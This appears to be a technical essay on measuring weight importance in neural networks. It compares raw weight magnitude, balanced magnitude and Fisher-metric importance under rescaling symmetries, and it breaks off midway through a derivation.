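# Fisher-metric importance and raw weight magnitude under reparameterization of neural networks

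## Weights, rescaling and the Fisher matrix

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, whose values come from training. An engineer who prunes a trained network (deletes weights to save memory and computation) has to decide which weights to delete first, and a researcher who tries to understand the network from its weights has to decide which to look at. Both need a measure of importance that gives one number per weight. The simplest is weight magnitude, the absolute value of the weight as stored. It needs no data, and *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (Berman, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as by far the most widely used criterion for pruning.

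Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so a weight can be tiny in one set and huge in another while every output stays the same. If importance concerns what the network does, it seems that the weight's importance should not change between these sets. Its magnitude then depends partly on the function and partly on which set of weights happens to represent it.

Researchers have responded in three ways. Some keep weight magnitude but first fix the scale by convention. Others replace it with a measure based on the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the network's output distribution changes when a weight changes, and which requires choosing a set of inputs to average over. A third group constructs measures from the weights alone that rescaling does not change. Comparing these approaches requires knowing which changes to the weights leave the network's function the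 same, and what the Fisher matrix is.

### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results to get a number z, and passes z through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, z). For any positive c,

max(0, cz) = c max(0, z).

If z is positive, both sides equal cz; if z is zero or negative, both equal 0. (With a negative c the equation fails.)

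A ReLU neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v contributes v max(0, u·x) to the output. Multiplying u by a positive number λ and dividing v by λ leaves the function unchanged, because λ factors out of the maximum and cancels. If the neuron has a bias, a constant added to u·x, it must be multiplied by λ too. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) start from this rescaling symmetry in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. Each hidden neuron has its own free λ, so a layer of 4,096 ReLU neurons has 4,096 scales that the function does not determine. Since λ has no upper limit, two settings that compute the same function can be arbitrarily far apart in ordinary distance, which is why Gonon and colleagues reject bounds based on that distance.

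More generally, a symmetry maps one parameter setting to another that computes the same function. A measure is invariant under a set of symmetries if none of them changes its value.

A network with four weights is enough to show what goes wrong with magnitude:

f(x) = v1 max(0, u1 x1) + v2 max(0, u2 x2), with (u1, v1) = (3, 2) and (u2, v2) = (1, 4).

When both inputs are positive, f(x) = 6 x1 + 4 x2. The weights, ranked by magnitude, are v2 = 4, u1 = 3, v1 = 2 and u2 = 1, so u2 is the first candidate for deletion. Rescaling the second neuron by 10 changes (u2, v2) from (1, 4) to (10, 0.4). Their product is still 4 and f is the same function, but u2 is now the largest weight in the network and v2 the smallest.

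The swap doesn't change the result of deleting only the smallest weight. That weight is u2 in the original network and v2 in the rescaled one, and deleting either removes the second neuron's contribution, leaving 6 max(0, x1). But rescaling the first neuron by 10 instead, to (30, 0.2), makes v1 the smallest weight, and deleting it leaves 4 max(0, x2). The same pruning rule can therefore produce different pruned networks from the same function, and the function doesn't determine which is right.

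The activation function determines how much of this freedom a network has. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible linear maps pass through each common activation, meaning that applying the map before the activation has the same effect as applying some invertible map after it. With no activation, every invertible matrix works. For ReLU, the maps are permutations of the neurons combined with positive rescaling. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, they are permutations only. In an experiment on a small image classifier, the researchers transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Random permutations with rescaling reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did, as one would expect if the later layers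 can undo permutations and rescaling exactly but cannot undo rotations at all.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Doubling z from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from about 0.84 to about 1.95, so a plain layer of GELU neurons lacks ReLU's rescaling symmetry. The two functions nearly coincide far from zero, so a neuron whose z is usually large in absolute value nearly has the symmetry.

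The known symmetries may not be the only ones. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) report in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, that permutations and sign flips account for all the redundancy in tanh networks under certain conditions. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond rescaling and permutation. For example, the neuron max(0, ax + b) outputs zero everywhere at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), but no rescaling or permutation links those two settings.

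### Layers followed by normalization

Normalization layers allow another kind of rescaling, in which no other weight has to compensate. Layer normalization takes the summed inputs of all the neurons in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the layer's whole weight matrix by a positive number scales the sums, their mean and their standard deviation by the same factor, which the division removes. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) point out in *Layer Normalization* that this works only for the matrix as a whole. Scaling a single neuron's incoming weights changes the standard deviation that all the neurons share, which changes the output. Batch normalization computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each neuron across a batch of examples, so each neuron's incoming weights can be rescaled independently.

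Most current language models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant of layer normalization that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that, as with layer normalization, the normalized output stays the same when the whole weight matrix is rescaled but changes when the weights of individual neurons are rescaled separately.

The type of normalization determines which weight magnitudes can be compared. Under layer normalization or RMSNorm, rescaling multiplies every weight in a matrix by the same factor, so the ranking of weights within the matrix is preserved, but comparisons with other matrices are arbitrary. Under batch normalization, each neuron's weights can be rescaled separately, so magnitudes are not comparable even between two neurons in the same layer.

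These results hold exactly only under conditions that real networks do not fully meet. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) states the scale invariance for the case where that constant is negligible. The position of the normalization matters more. Ba and colleagues note that normalizing the input before multiplying it by the weights does not give this invariance, and current transformers, the architecture behind language models, normalize at the entrance of each block. A block's output is added to a running sum, the residual stream, and only the sum is normalized next. Doubling one matrix therefore changes that block's share of the sum, so rescaling a matrix in a transformer at best leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), a paper on training methods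 that assumes exact scale invariance, calls the assumption a strong idealisation and lists biases, residual connections and the last unnormalized layer among the things that break it.

### Exact symmetries of current language models

Transformers do have exact symmetries, and large ones. Most come from places where two matrices meet with no activation function between them.

An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text, uses four matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine how strongly one position attends to another. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what information moves. The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product of W_Q and the transpose of W_K. As Zhao and colleagues set out, multiplying W_Q on the right by A⁻¹ and W_K on the right by Aᵀ therefore leaves the scores unchanged for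 any invertible matrix A. Similarly, inserting any invertible matrix after W_V and its inverse before W_O leaves the product of W_V and W_O unchanged. The individual matrices are therefore defined only up to these changes of basis, although the products are fixed.

Position encoding removes much of the freedom to change the basis of a head's queries and keys. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. A change of basis must then commute with all those rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) reports that this leaves only one rotation and one positive rescaling for each pair. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) reports that, if each query has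 D entries, a head has D² undetermined query-key parameters without RoPE and D with it. Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head, reduces the number further because heads that share a key cannot change basis independently. For 32 heads in 8 groups with D = 128, RoPE and grouping together reduce the count from 524,288 per layer to 1,024.

RoPE preserves the value-output freedom because it does not rotate the values. In *FPTQuant*, van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) use this freedom to apply a separate invertible matrix to each value head. They also note that when a model applies RMSNorm to its queries and keys before RoPE, the query-key rotations are no longer symmetries if the normalization multiplies each channel by a learned gain.

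The other half of a transformer block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), now usually has a gate. It computes two projections of its input, called "gate" and "up", applies a smooth activation to the gate projection, multiplies the two together entry by entry, and sends the result through a "down" projection. Because the up projection is linear, multiplying one channel's up weights by a positive c and dividing the matching down weights by c leaves the output unchanged, as Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. This is the same rescaling symmetry, with one free scale per channel, even though the block contains no ReLU, and it leaves the gate weights unchanged. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) shows that a ReLU gate would also allow scale to be traded between the gate and up projections, but that SiLU and GELU, the usual choices, generally break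 this symmetry.

RMSNorm gains allow another rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. The normalization multiplies each channel by its gain just before a projection, so a gain of 0.1 followed by a weight of 5 has the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 0.5. *LIRQuant* (2026), a method for storing models at low numerical precision, first multiplies all the gains into the projections that follow them. One can then rotate the entire residual stream, as van Breugel and colleagues also do, by building the rotation into every matrix that writes to the stream and its inverse into every matrix that reads from it. RMSNorm without gains commutes with rotations, so the function does not change.

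Some of these symmetries cause more trouble for a measure of importance than others. Rescaling changes a weight's size but not its place in the network, so u2 is still the weight from x2 into the second neuron whether its value is 1 or 10. A change of basis or a rotation of the residual stream replaces each weight with a mixture of many. No new weight then corresponds to the old one, so their importance cannot be compared, and the function alone does not determine the importance of a particular entry of W_V.

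Kim rescaled the query and key matrices, or the value and output matrices, of attention heads in trained models, using a different factor for each head. After checking that predictions had not changed, Kim ranked the heads by the size of their gradients, another common measure of importance. Gradients shrink when weights are scaled up, so gradient rankings depend on the scaling, as magnitude rankings do. Over 66 comparisons on language classifiers, the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the worst case, Kim used each ranking to remove the lowest 15 percent of heads from a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The two rankings disagreed on four of the 22 heads removed. The model pruned using the ranking from the original weights scored 50.92 percent, about what guessing would achieve, while the one pruned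 using the ranking from the rescaled weights scored 94.84 percent.

Training had left the paired matrices fairly close to balanced in the eight public models that Kim examined, where balancing them took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But even the mildest rescalings in the tests changed which heads ranked highest, and engineers routinely rescale and rotate weights when they compress models, as *FPTQuant* and *LIRQuant* do. A downloaded compressed model may well have weights that an earlier step rescaled or rotated.

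### The Fisher matrix and Fisher importance

A weight's importance can also be measured by how much the output changes when the weight changes. This requires a measure of the difference between two outputs. For an input x, a language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token, p(y | x, θ), where θ stands for all the weights. A network that outputs a plain number can be treated the same way if the number is taken as the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance.

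The usual measure of difference between distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and R it is

KL(P, R) = the sum over y of P(y) log(P(y) / R(y)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. To compare two networks, one computes the divergence between their output distributions for each input and averages over an input distribution q(x).

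For small changes to the weights there is a shortcut. Let g be the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to the weights: a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the log-probability of y rises as that weight rises. The Fisher matrix is the average of the outer product of g with itself,

F = E[g g^T],

with x drawn from q(x) and y drawn from the model's own output distribution at x. It has one row and one column per weight. For a small change d,

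average KL ≈ ½ d^T F d.

Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, recommends understanding F first as the second derivative of the KL divergence at the point where the two distributions match. For a change d in the weights, the first-order term vanishes because the divergence is never negative and equals zero at d = 0, so it has a minimum there. The quantity d^T F d is the Fisher length of the change, about twice the average KL divergence it causes.

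For example, shifting the mean of a normal distribution by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 between the old and new distributions when the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.005 when it is 10. The parameter changes by the same amount in both cases, but the second pair of distributions is far harder to tell apart.

The Fisher matrix F depends on the input distribution q(x). Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, derives F from the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, p(y | x, θ) q(x). Since q(x) does not depend on the weights, it drops out of the gradient, but it still determines how much each input counts in the average. In practice q(x) is unavailable, and a sample of training inputs takes its place. The outputs y should still come from the model. Using the labels in the data instead gives the "empirical Fisher", which is generally a different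 matrix, and both Martens and Berman and colleagues warn against treating it as the real one.

Setting weight i to zero is the change d that equals −w_i in position i and 0 elsewhere. Its Fisher length is

w_i^2 F_ii,

and this is Fisher importance. It needs only the diagonal entry of F because only one weight moves. The literature has several versions. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018) derives a score of this type for whole features, as a local approximation to the KL divergence that removing a feature causes. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses half of w_i^2 F_ii, and Berman and colleagues use its square root in the simplest case of their method. Neither change affects the ranking. A more elaborate score, which *Fishers for Free?* also gives, lets the remaining weights adjust to make up for the deletion and needs the inverse of F.

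In the four-weight network, suppose the output is normal with mean f(x) and variance 1, and suppose x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables. The diagonal entry of F for a weight is then the average of the squared derivative of f with respect to that weight. For u2, the derivative is v2 x2 when x2 is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of x2², with negative values of x2 counted as zero, is ½, so the entry is 16 × ½ = 8 and the Fisher importance of u2 is 1² × 8 = 8. The importance of v2 is 4² × ½, which is also 8, as it should be, because setting either weight to zero removes the same neuron's contribution to the output. The importance of u1 and of v1 is 18, so the second neuron matters less than the first, although it has the largest weight in the network as originally stored. After the rescaling to (10, 0.4), the entry for u2 drops to 0.08 and the square of u2 rises to 100,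 so the importance of u2 is still 8.

Changing the inputs can change the importance of u2 even when the weights stay the same. If the standard deviation of x2 is 3 instead of 1, the importance of u2 rises ninefold to 72, compared with 18 for the first neuron. If x2 is never positive, the importance of u2 is 0.

In this example the Fisher length is exactly twice the KL divergence, even for the full step to zero, because f is linear in u2 over that range. This equality need not hold in a deep network. Berman and colleagues object to the standard use of F in pruning partly because deleting a large weight is a large change.

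### Moving to another setting or renaming the same one

People often explain the appeal of the Fisher matrix by saying that it is "invariant under reparameterization". *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) separates two meanings of this phrase. A symmetry moves the network to a different parameter setting in the same space, and the same formula turns both settings into the same function. A change of coordinates describes the same setting with different numbers, just as a point on a map can be given in miles or kilometres, so the formula that turns the numbers into a function has to change too.

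Kristiadi and colleagues point out that lengths under any metric, including the ordinary Euclidean one, are invariant under a change of coordinates. A metric is a rule that assigns lengths to small changes, and its matrix form depends on the coordinates. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old, a change d becomes Jd and a metric G becomes J^{-T} G J^{-1}. The J's cancel, so the squared length d^T G d stays the same. Lengths appear to change only when someone forgets to convert the metric, typically because it was the identity matrix and had been left out of the formula.

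The pair (10, 0.4) can describe either a change of coordinates or a symmetry, and the squared Euclidean length of zeroing u2 depends on which it is. Under a change of coordinates, the network still has u2 = 1 and v2 = 4, but they are recorded as a = 10 u2 and b = v2/10. Zeroing u2 then changes a by −10. The Euclidean metric, converted to the new coordinates, weights squared changes in a by 1/100, so the squared length is 100/100 = 1, as before. Under a symmetry, u2 is actually 10 and v2 is 0.4. The Euclidean metric is the identity at every setting of the weights, so the squared length of zeroing u2 is 100.

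Berman and colleagues argue that reparameterization leaves the Fisher metric unchanged but changes the Euclidean length behind weight magnitude. On Kristiadi and colleagues' account, the two metrics behave the same way under a change of coordinates, so this argument cannot rest on coordinates alone. The Fisher matrix has a further property. Computing it afresh at the rescaled setting, with no record of the rescaling, gives 0.08 for u2, the same value that the conversion rule gives from the original 8. Kristiadi and colleagues leave invariance under symmetries to future work, so their results neither establish this property nor count against it. Kim's phrase "parameter coordinates" can mislead, because the rescaled models in that paper are new settings in the same space, which makes the rescalings symmetries in the sense used here.

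The symmetries also give the Fisher matrix directions of zero length. At (u2, v2) = (1, 4), a small step in the direction (1, −4) raises u2 and lowers v2 in proportion, as a slight rescaling does. To first order, the step changes neither the product of the two weights nor f. The block of F for these two weights has rows (8, 2) and (2, ½), so the Fisher length of the direction (1, −4) is 8 − 16 + 8 = 0, whereas a proper metric gives every nonzero change a positive length. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that, in general, the Fisher matrix is singular in networks with more parameters than their outputs can determine, meaning that it has directions of zero length and no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal, but by their account a damped matrix no longer simply measures distance between output distributions.

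## The view that weight magnitude is informative once the scale is fixed

A defender of weight magnitude can accept that rescaling changes the sizes of weights without changing the network's function, and still use magnitude to measure importance. Training ends at only some of the weight settings that compute the same function, and those tend to have similar scales. Where training doesn't determine the scale, a rule can fix it before anyone compares weights.

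### Weight decay and balanced weights

Most training runs use weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Rescaling a neuron changes this penalty but not the function, so training with weight decay favours the equivalent settings with the smallest penalty. For a neuron with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v,

u² + v² = (|u| − |v|)² + 2|uv|.

Rescaling keeps uv fixed, so the sum of squares u² + v² is smallest when |u| = |v|. In the four-weight network, balancing the first neuron changes (3, 2) to about (2.45, 2.45) and lowers its sum of squares from 13 to 12. Balancing the second neuron changes (1, 4) to (2, 2) and lowers its sum of squares from 17 to 8. The second neuron's rescaled pair, (10, 0.4), also becomes (2, 2). Both weights of the second neuron now rank below both weights of the first, as they do by Fisher importance for standard normal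 inputs.

For a neuron with many weights, the lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors replace |u| and |v|. At any minimum of the loss with weight decay, the two vectors have equal length at every ReLU neuron. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) proves this "neural balance theorem" by minimizing the penalty over the rescaling factor, and *PathProx* (2022) extends it to the channels of convolutional networks. When the two vectors are balanced, half the sum of their squared lengths equals the product of their lengths, which rescaling cannot change. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) uses this to show that solutions found with weight decay also solve a problem that penalizes the product directly.

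The theorem describes a minimum, and training may stop well before reaching one. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated how quickly a two-layer ReLU network approaches balance when trained with infinitely small steps. If the decay coefficient is k, the difference between the squared lengths shrinks in proportion to e^(−2kt), whatever the data, where t is roughly the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Gonon and colleagues trained an image classifier for 90 passes through the data in batches of 1,024, with k = 0.0001 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold three times. For that schedule, t is about 4,100, so a plain ReLU network would keep about 44 percent of its initial imbalance. With momentum at its usual setting of 0.9, the effective steps are ten times larger, and less than 0.1 percent would remain.

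The argument breaks down for weights that feed a normalization layer. These weights can shrink without any outgoing weight growing to compensate, so the penalty keeps falling until they reach zero. Finite step sizes keep them from vanishing. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient g is perpendicular to such a weight vector w. By Pythagoras, a step of size η therefore adds η²|g|² to the squared length of w, while weight decay with coefficient k removes about 2ηk|w|². The two cancel when |w|² = η|g|²/(2k). The scale of a normalized layer thus depends on the learning rate and the decay coefficient, neither of which is a property of the function.

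### Training without weight decay

Even without weight decay, the scale at the end of training is not arbitrary. Since rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the loss L unchanged, L(λu, v/λ) = L(u, v) for every positive λ. Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

u · ∂L/∂u − v · ∂L/∂v = 0.

Under gradient flow, the idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The squared length |u|² therefore changes at the rate −2u · ∂L/∂u, and |v|² at the rate −2v · ∂L/∂v. These rates are equal, so |u|² − |v|² stays constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved this for every hidden neuron in deep networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. Kunin and colleagues derive it from a general rule similar to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved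 quantities.

A network that starts with small weights therefore ends nearly balanced. If the second neuron starts at (0.1, 0.2), its imbalance u² − v² is −0.03. When training has raised the product uv to 4, the only positive pair with that imbalance is about (1.996, 2.004). To end at (10, 0.4), the neuron would have had to start with an imbalance of 99.84. Du and colleagues offer this as the reason the layers of trained networks usually have similar magnitudes.

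The size of the initial imbalance depends on the widths of the layers. Common initialization schemes give each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs its neuron receives. If a layer of 500 neurons receives 500 inputs and feeds 10 outputs, the squared length of each neuron's incoming weights starts out about 50 times that of its outgoing weights. Gradient flow preserves the difference between the two squared lengths, but this difference matters less as the weights grow.

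*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) makes explicit that the conservation law also requires an activation that commutes with positive scaling. The law fails for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, because Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, so the two rates no longer cancel. Finite steps also break the law, as Kunin and colleagues confirmed on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier.

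Two kinds of departure from gradient flow push weights towards balance, and one is taking steps large enough to make the weights oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) study this case in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*. For the loss ½(uv − y)², they find that the oscillation shrinks the imbalance and that training can settle on a solution only where u² + v² is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With y = 4 and η = 0.2, the limit is 10. The balanced solution (2, 2) is stable because its u² + v² is 8, but (1, 4), with 17, and (10, 0.4), with about 100, are not. The oscillation dies out once the weights are within the limit, so the imbalance usually stops shrinking before it reaches zero.

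The other departure is the noise from computing gradients on small random batches. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that when a neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, this noise drives the imbalance towards zero even without weight decay. With more weights, the noise equalizes the total gradient variance on the two sides of the neuron. In their ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons, the gradient noise balanced exactly but the weight lengths only approximately. Gradient variance depends on the training data, so the scale that training reaches does too. They also point out that the balance condition involves only diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix if the loss is read as a log-probability. A weight's magnitude may therefore already reflect some of the information about the inputs that Fisher importance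 uses explicitly.

### Magnitude as an invariant quantity

One can also rescale every neuron to a standard scale before ranking the weights, without relying on training. If the rule for choosing the scale produces the same weights from every rescaled version of a network, the resulting magnitudes are invariant to rescaling. For a neuron with one weight on each side, u and v, balancing gives both a magnitude of √|uv|, which is 2 for the second neuron whether one starts from (1, 4) or (10, 0.4).

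In *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) show how to balance the lengths of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors in deep networks, where balancing one layer disturbs the next. Their algorithm goes through the hidden layers in turn. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by the square root of the ratio of outgoing to incoming length, and divides the outgoing weights by the same number. They prove that if every hidden neuron has at least one incoming and one outgoing connection, repeated passes converge to the unique setting with the smallest sum of squared weights among all rescaled versions that compute the same function.

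Balancing the weights answers much of the complaint that magnitude is arbitrary. Dong and Cheng (2026) argue in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* that complexity should be defined for a whole class of equivalent parameter settings rather than for one member of it. Balanced magnitude has the same value for all settings that differ only by rescaling. Berman and colleagues call magnitude pruning "the correct geometric measure evaluated in the wrong metric", but balancing before pruning replaces the raw Euclidean length with one that rescaling cannot change.

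Balancing does not determine the basis used inside an attention head. Rotating the basis between the value and output matrices leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so neither weight decay nor the smallest-norm rule selects a basis.

### The ResNet-18 rescaling experiment

Gonon and colleagues tested how rescaling affects magnitude pruning. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using the schedule described above. In some runs they then rescaled the trained network. For pairs of consecutive convolutional layers within a block, they randomly drew a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096 for each channel, multiplied the channel's weights in the first layer by it, and divided the matching weights in the second layer by it. They also multiplied the bias and stored mean of the batch normalization layer between the two by the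 factor, so the network's predictions stayed the same.

They next deleted the lowest-ranked weights across all the convolutional layers and the final layer together. They reset the surviving weights to the values they had after the fifth pass of the original training, a standard step called rewinding, and retrained them for the remaining 85 passes with the deleted weights held at zero. Rescaling could therefore affect the result only by changing which weights were deleted. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with path-magnitude, which scores each weight by summing the absolute products of the weights along every path through it and is unaffected by rescaling. The unpruned network classified 67.7 percent of test images correctly.

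| Share of weights deleted | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, weights as trained | 69.0 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Magnitude, after random rescaling | 68.8 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 15.8 |
| Path-magnitude, with or without rescaling | 68.6 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.0 |

The collapse occurs because dividing a channel's outgoing weights by 4,096 puts them at the bottom of the ranking, however much the network relies on them. The channel's incoming weights move to the top and survive, but the deletions may leave no outgoing weights to pass on their output.

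On the weights as trained, however, magnitude did better than path-magnitude at every level, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The differences are small and the researchers did not tune either method, but invariance by itself did not improve accuracy.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce factors of 4,096. Kim measured public models and found paired attention matrices within about 20 percent of balance, and the stability limit on u² + v² rules out extreme settings at ordinary learning rates, at least in the simple case. Batch normalization makes the test even more artificial, because if training resumed on the rescaled network, the layer would recompute its variance and cancel the factor applied to the first layer. The experiment is good evidence that stored magnitudes are unreliable after someone has rescaled a network, but weak evidence that they are unreliable in a network fresh from training.

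Gonon and colleagues make the narrower claim that their measure withstands arbitrary rescaling, including rescaling by an adversary. This matters for compressed models because an earlier step may have rescaled their weights. A defender of magnitude would respond by balancing the network before pruning it, so that the choice of deleted weights would not depend on the random rescaling factors. The experiment did not include such a run, so it does not show how well magnitude pruning would have worked after balancing.

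### Which scale to fix

Invariance under rescaling does not determine which scale to use. Instead of balancing, one can rescale each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, a normalization that Gonon and colleagues use in one of their bounds. The resulting ranking of weights is also invariant, but the order can differ. In the four-weight network, (u1, v1) becomes (1, 6) and (u2, v2) becomes (1, 4), so deleting the two smallest weights removes u1 and u2 and makes the output zero for every input. With balanced weights, the two smallest are u2 and v2. Deleting them keeps the more important neuron, and the network still computes 6 max(0, x1).

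Balancing can fix the scale in more than one way. Stock and colleagues prove that, for any positive p, a unique setting of the scales minimizes the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values, and different values of p generally give different scales. They also consider versions that weight each layer's contribution by its depth or size. Weight decay is a reason to choose p = 2 with equal weighting, because the network was trained with that penalty. But an engineer may set different decay coefficients for different layers. Minimizing k₁u² + k₂v² for a fixed product uv gives |u|/|v| = √(k₂/k₁), so two training runs with different coefficients could arrive at the same function with different rankings of its weights.

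The balanced scale also makes each incoming weight smaller when a neuron has more inputs, because the length of the whole incoming vector must match that of the outgoing weight. Suppose neuron A has one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Neuron B has 100 equal incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and the product of each incoming weight and the outgoing weight is 2. Balancing B makes each of its incoming weights about 0.45, so they rank below A's incoming weight of 1, although each connects its input to the output twice as strongly.

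Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, look for a principled way to choose the scale. They show that several common criteria, including the smallest weight norm, the smallest gradient norm and the best-conditioned curvature, select the same scale in toy examples but not in larger models. Their criterion uses the vector of all path products, in which each entry is the product of the weights along one path from input to output. Rescaling leaves this vector unchanged but affects how it moves during training. Under gradient flow, its velocity is −P times the gradient of the loss with respect to the path products, where P = JJᵀ and J is the matrix of derivatives of the path products with respect to the weights. If P were the identity, training would follow the steepest descent in the path products. Their method, PathCond, therefore picks the rescaling that brings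 P as close as possible to a multiple of the identity.

A ResNet-18 has about 10⁵³ paths, far too many to write P down. The method instead uses the smaller matrix JᵀJ, which has one row per weight and the same nonzero eigenvalues as P. It measures closeness with a function of the determinant and trace that needs only the diagonal of this matrix. One backward pass computes the diagonal, and the remaining problem is convex, with one unknown per hidden neuron.

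In the four-weight network, this criterion gives the balanced weights again. The diagonal entry is v² for each u and u² for each v, and minimizing the criterion here means minimizing the sum of these entries. The result would differ if both inputs fed both neurons. With the products of incoming length and outgoing weight still at 6 and 4, PathCond would give about 2.52 and 2.38 for the first neuron and 1.92 and 2.08 for the second. Balancing would give 2.45 for both values in the first neuron and 2 for both in the second. Differences this small would change the ranking only of nearly equal weights.

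Lebeurrier and colleagues applied PathCond once, before training, to CIFAR-10 classifiers. Fully connected networks reached 99 percent training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs, while Equi-normalization gave no improvement. A convolutional network reached 80 percent test accuracy, compared with 77 percent for both alternatives. These results are a reason to prefer one scale for training, but they do not show that weights that are large at that scale matter more to the trained function, because the researchers neither pruned the networks nor ranked their weights.

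### Magnitude in language models

Magnitude has a good record as a pruning rule. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) calls it a simple, robust baseline and cites earlier work in which it stayed competitive across architectures with careful scheduling of the pruning. For language models, researchers now often multiply magnitude by a data-dependent factor. Wanda, a widely used method, uses the norm of the activations each weight receives. Berman and colleagues note that this one change recovers much of the performance of curvature-based methods that require far more computation.

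*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) tests how much the data contributes by removing the gradient factor from its score and keeping everything else the same. The full score multiplies a weight's magnitude by the average absolute value of its gradient. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With half the weights of LLaMA-3.2-3B deleted, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.20 for magnitude alone and 10.14 for the full score. With 90 percent deleted, the figures were 58.04 and 36.01. For the smaller model OPT-1.3B at 90 percent, they were 118.31 and 54.64. Averaging the signed gradients instead of their absolute values, so that opposite gradients cancel, gave a perplexity of 17.20 for LLaMA at 50 percent, worse than magnitude alone.

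This score uses first derivatives rather than curvature. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which aims at extreme pruning, combines magnitude with an estimate of curvature because the curvature itself takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters. *Less is MoE* (2026) reports that average squared gradients work better than magnitude for trimming mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.

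Such comparisons do not show whether magnitude fails because its scale is arbitrary or because it does not depend on the inputs. Multiplying magnitude by the gradient addresses both problems, since rescaling a weight by λ divides its gradient by λ and leaves the product unchanged. *Less is MoE* scores each weight by its squared gradient alone, and this score outperformed magnitude even though rescaling changes it too. That result suggests that the inputs matter a good deal.

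## The view that the Fisher metric gives the right measure of importance

Rescaling cannot change the size of a balanced weight, but balance is itself a chosen convention. The Fisher metric needs no convention about scale because it measures a change to the weights by its effect on the outputs. Some researchers also hold that this metric is the only suitable one. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, calls the Fisher matrix "the unique metric tensor" for a network's parameter space. The metric's invariance has a short proof, but its uniqueness comes from a theorem about single probability distributions, and a network that takes inputs has a distribution for each input.

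### Why rescaling leaves Fisher importance unchanged

Rescaling multiplies each weight by a fixed positive number, so a diagonal matrix D can represent it. Rescaling the second neuron of the four-weight network by 10 corresponds to a D with entries 10 for u2, 1/10 for v2 and 1 for the other two weights. Since D preserves the function at every setting θ,

log p(y | x, Dθ) = log p(y | x, θ).

Now differentiate both sides with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the left side gives D times the gradient at Dθ, and the right side gives the gradient at θ. Therefore

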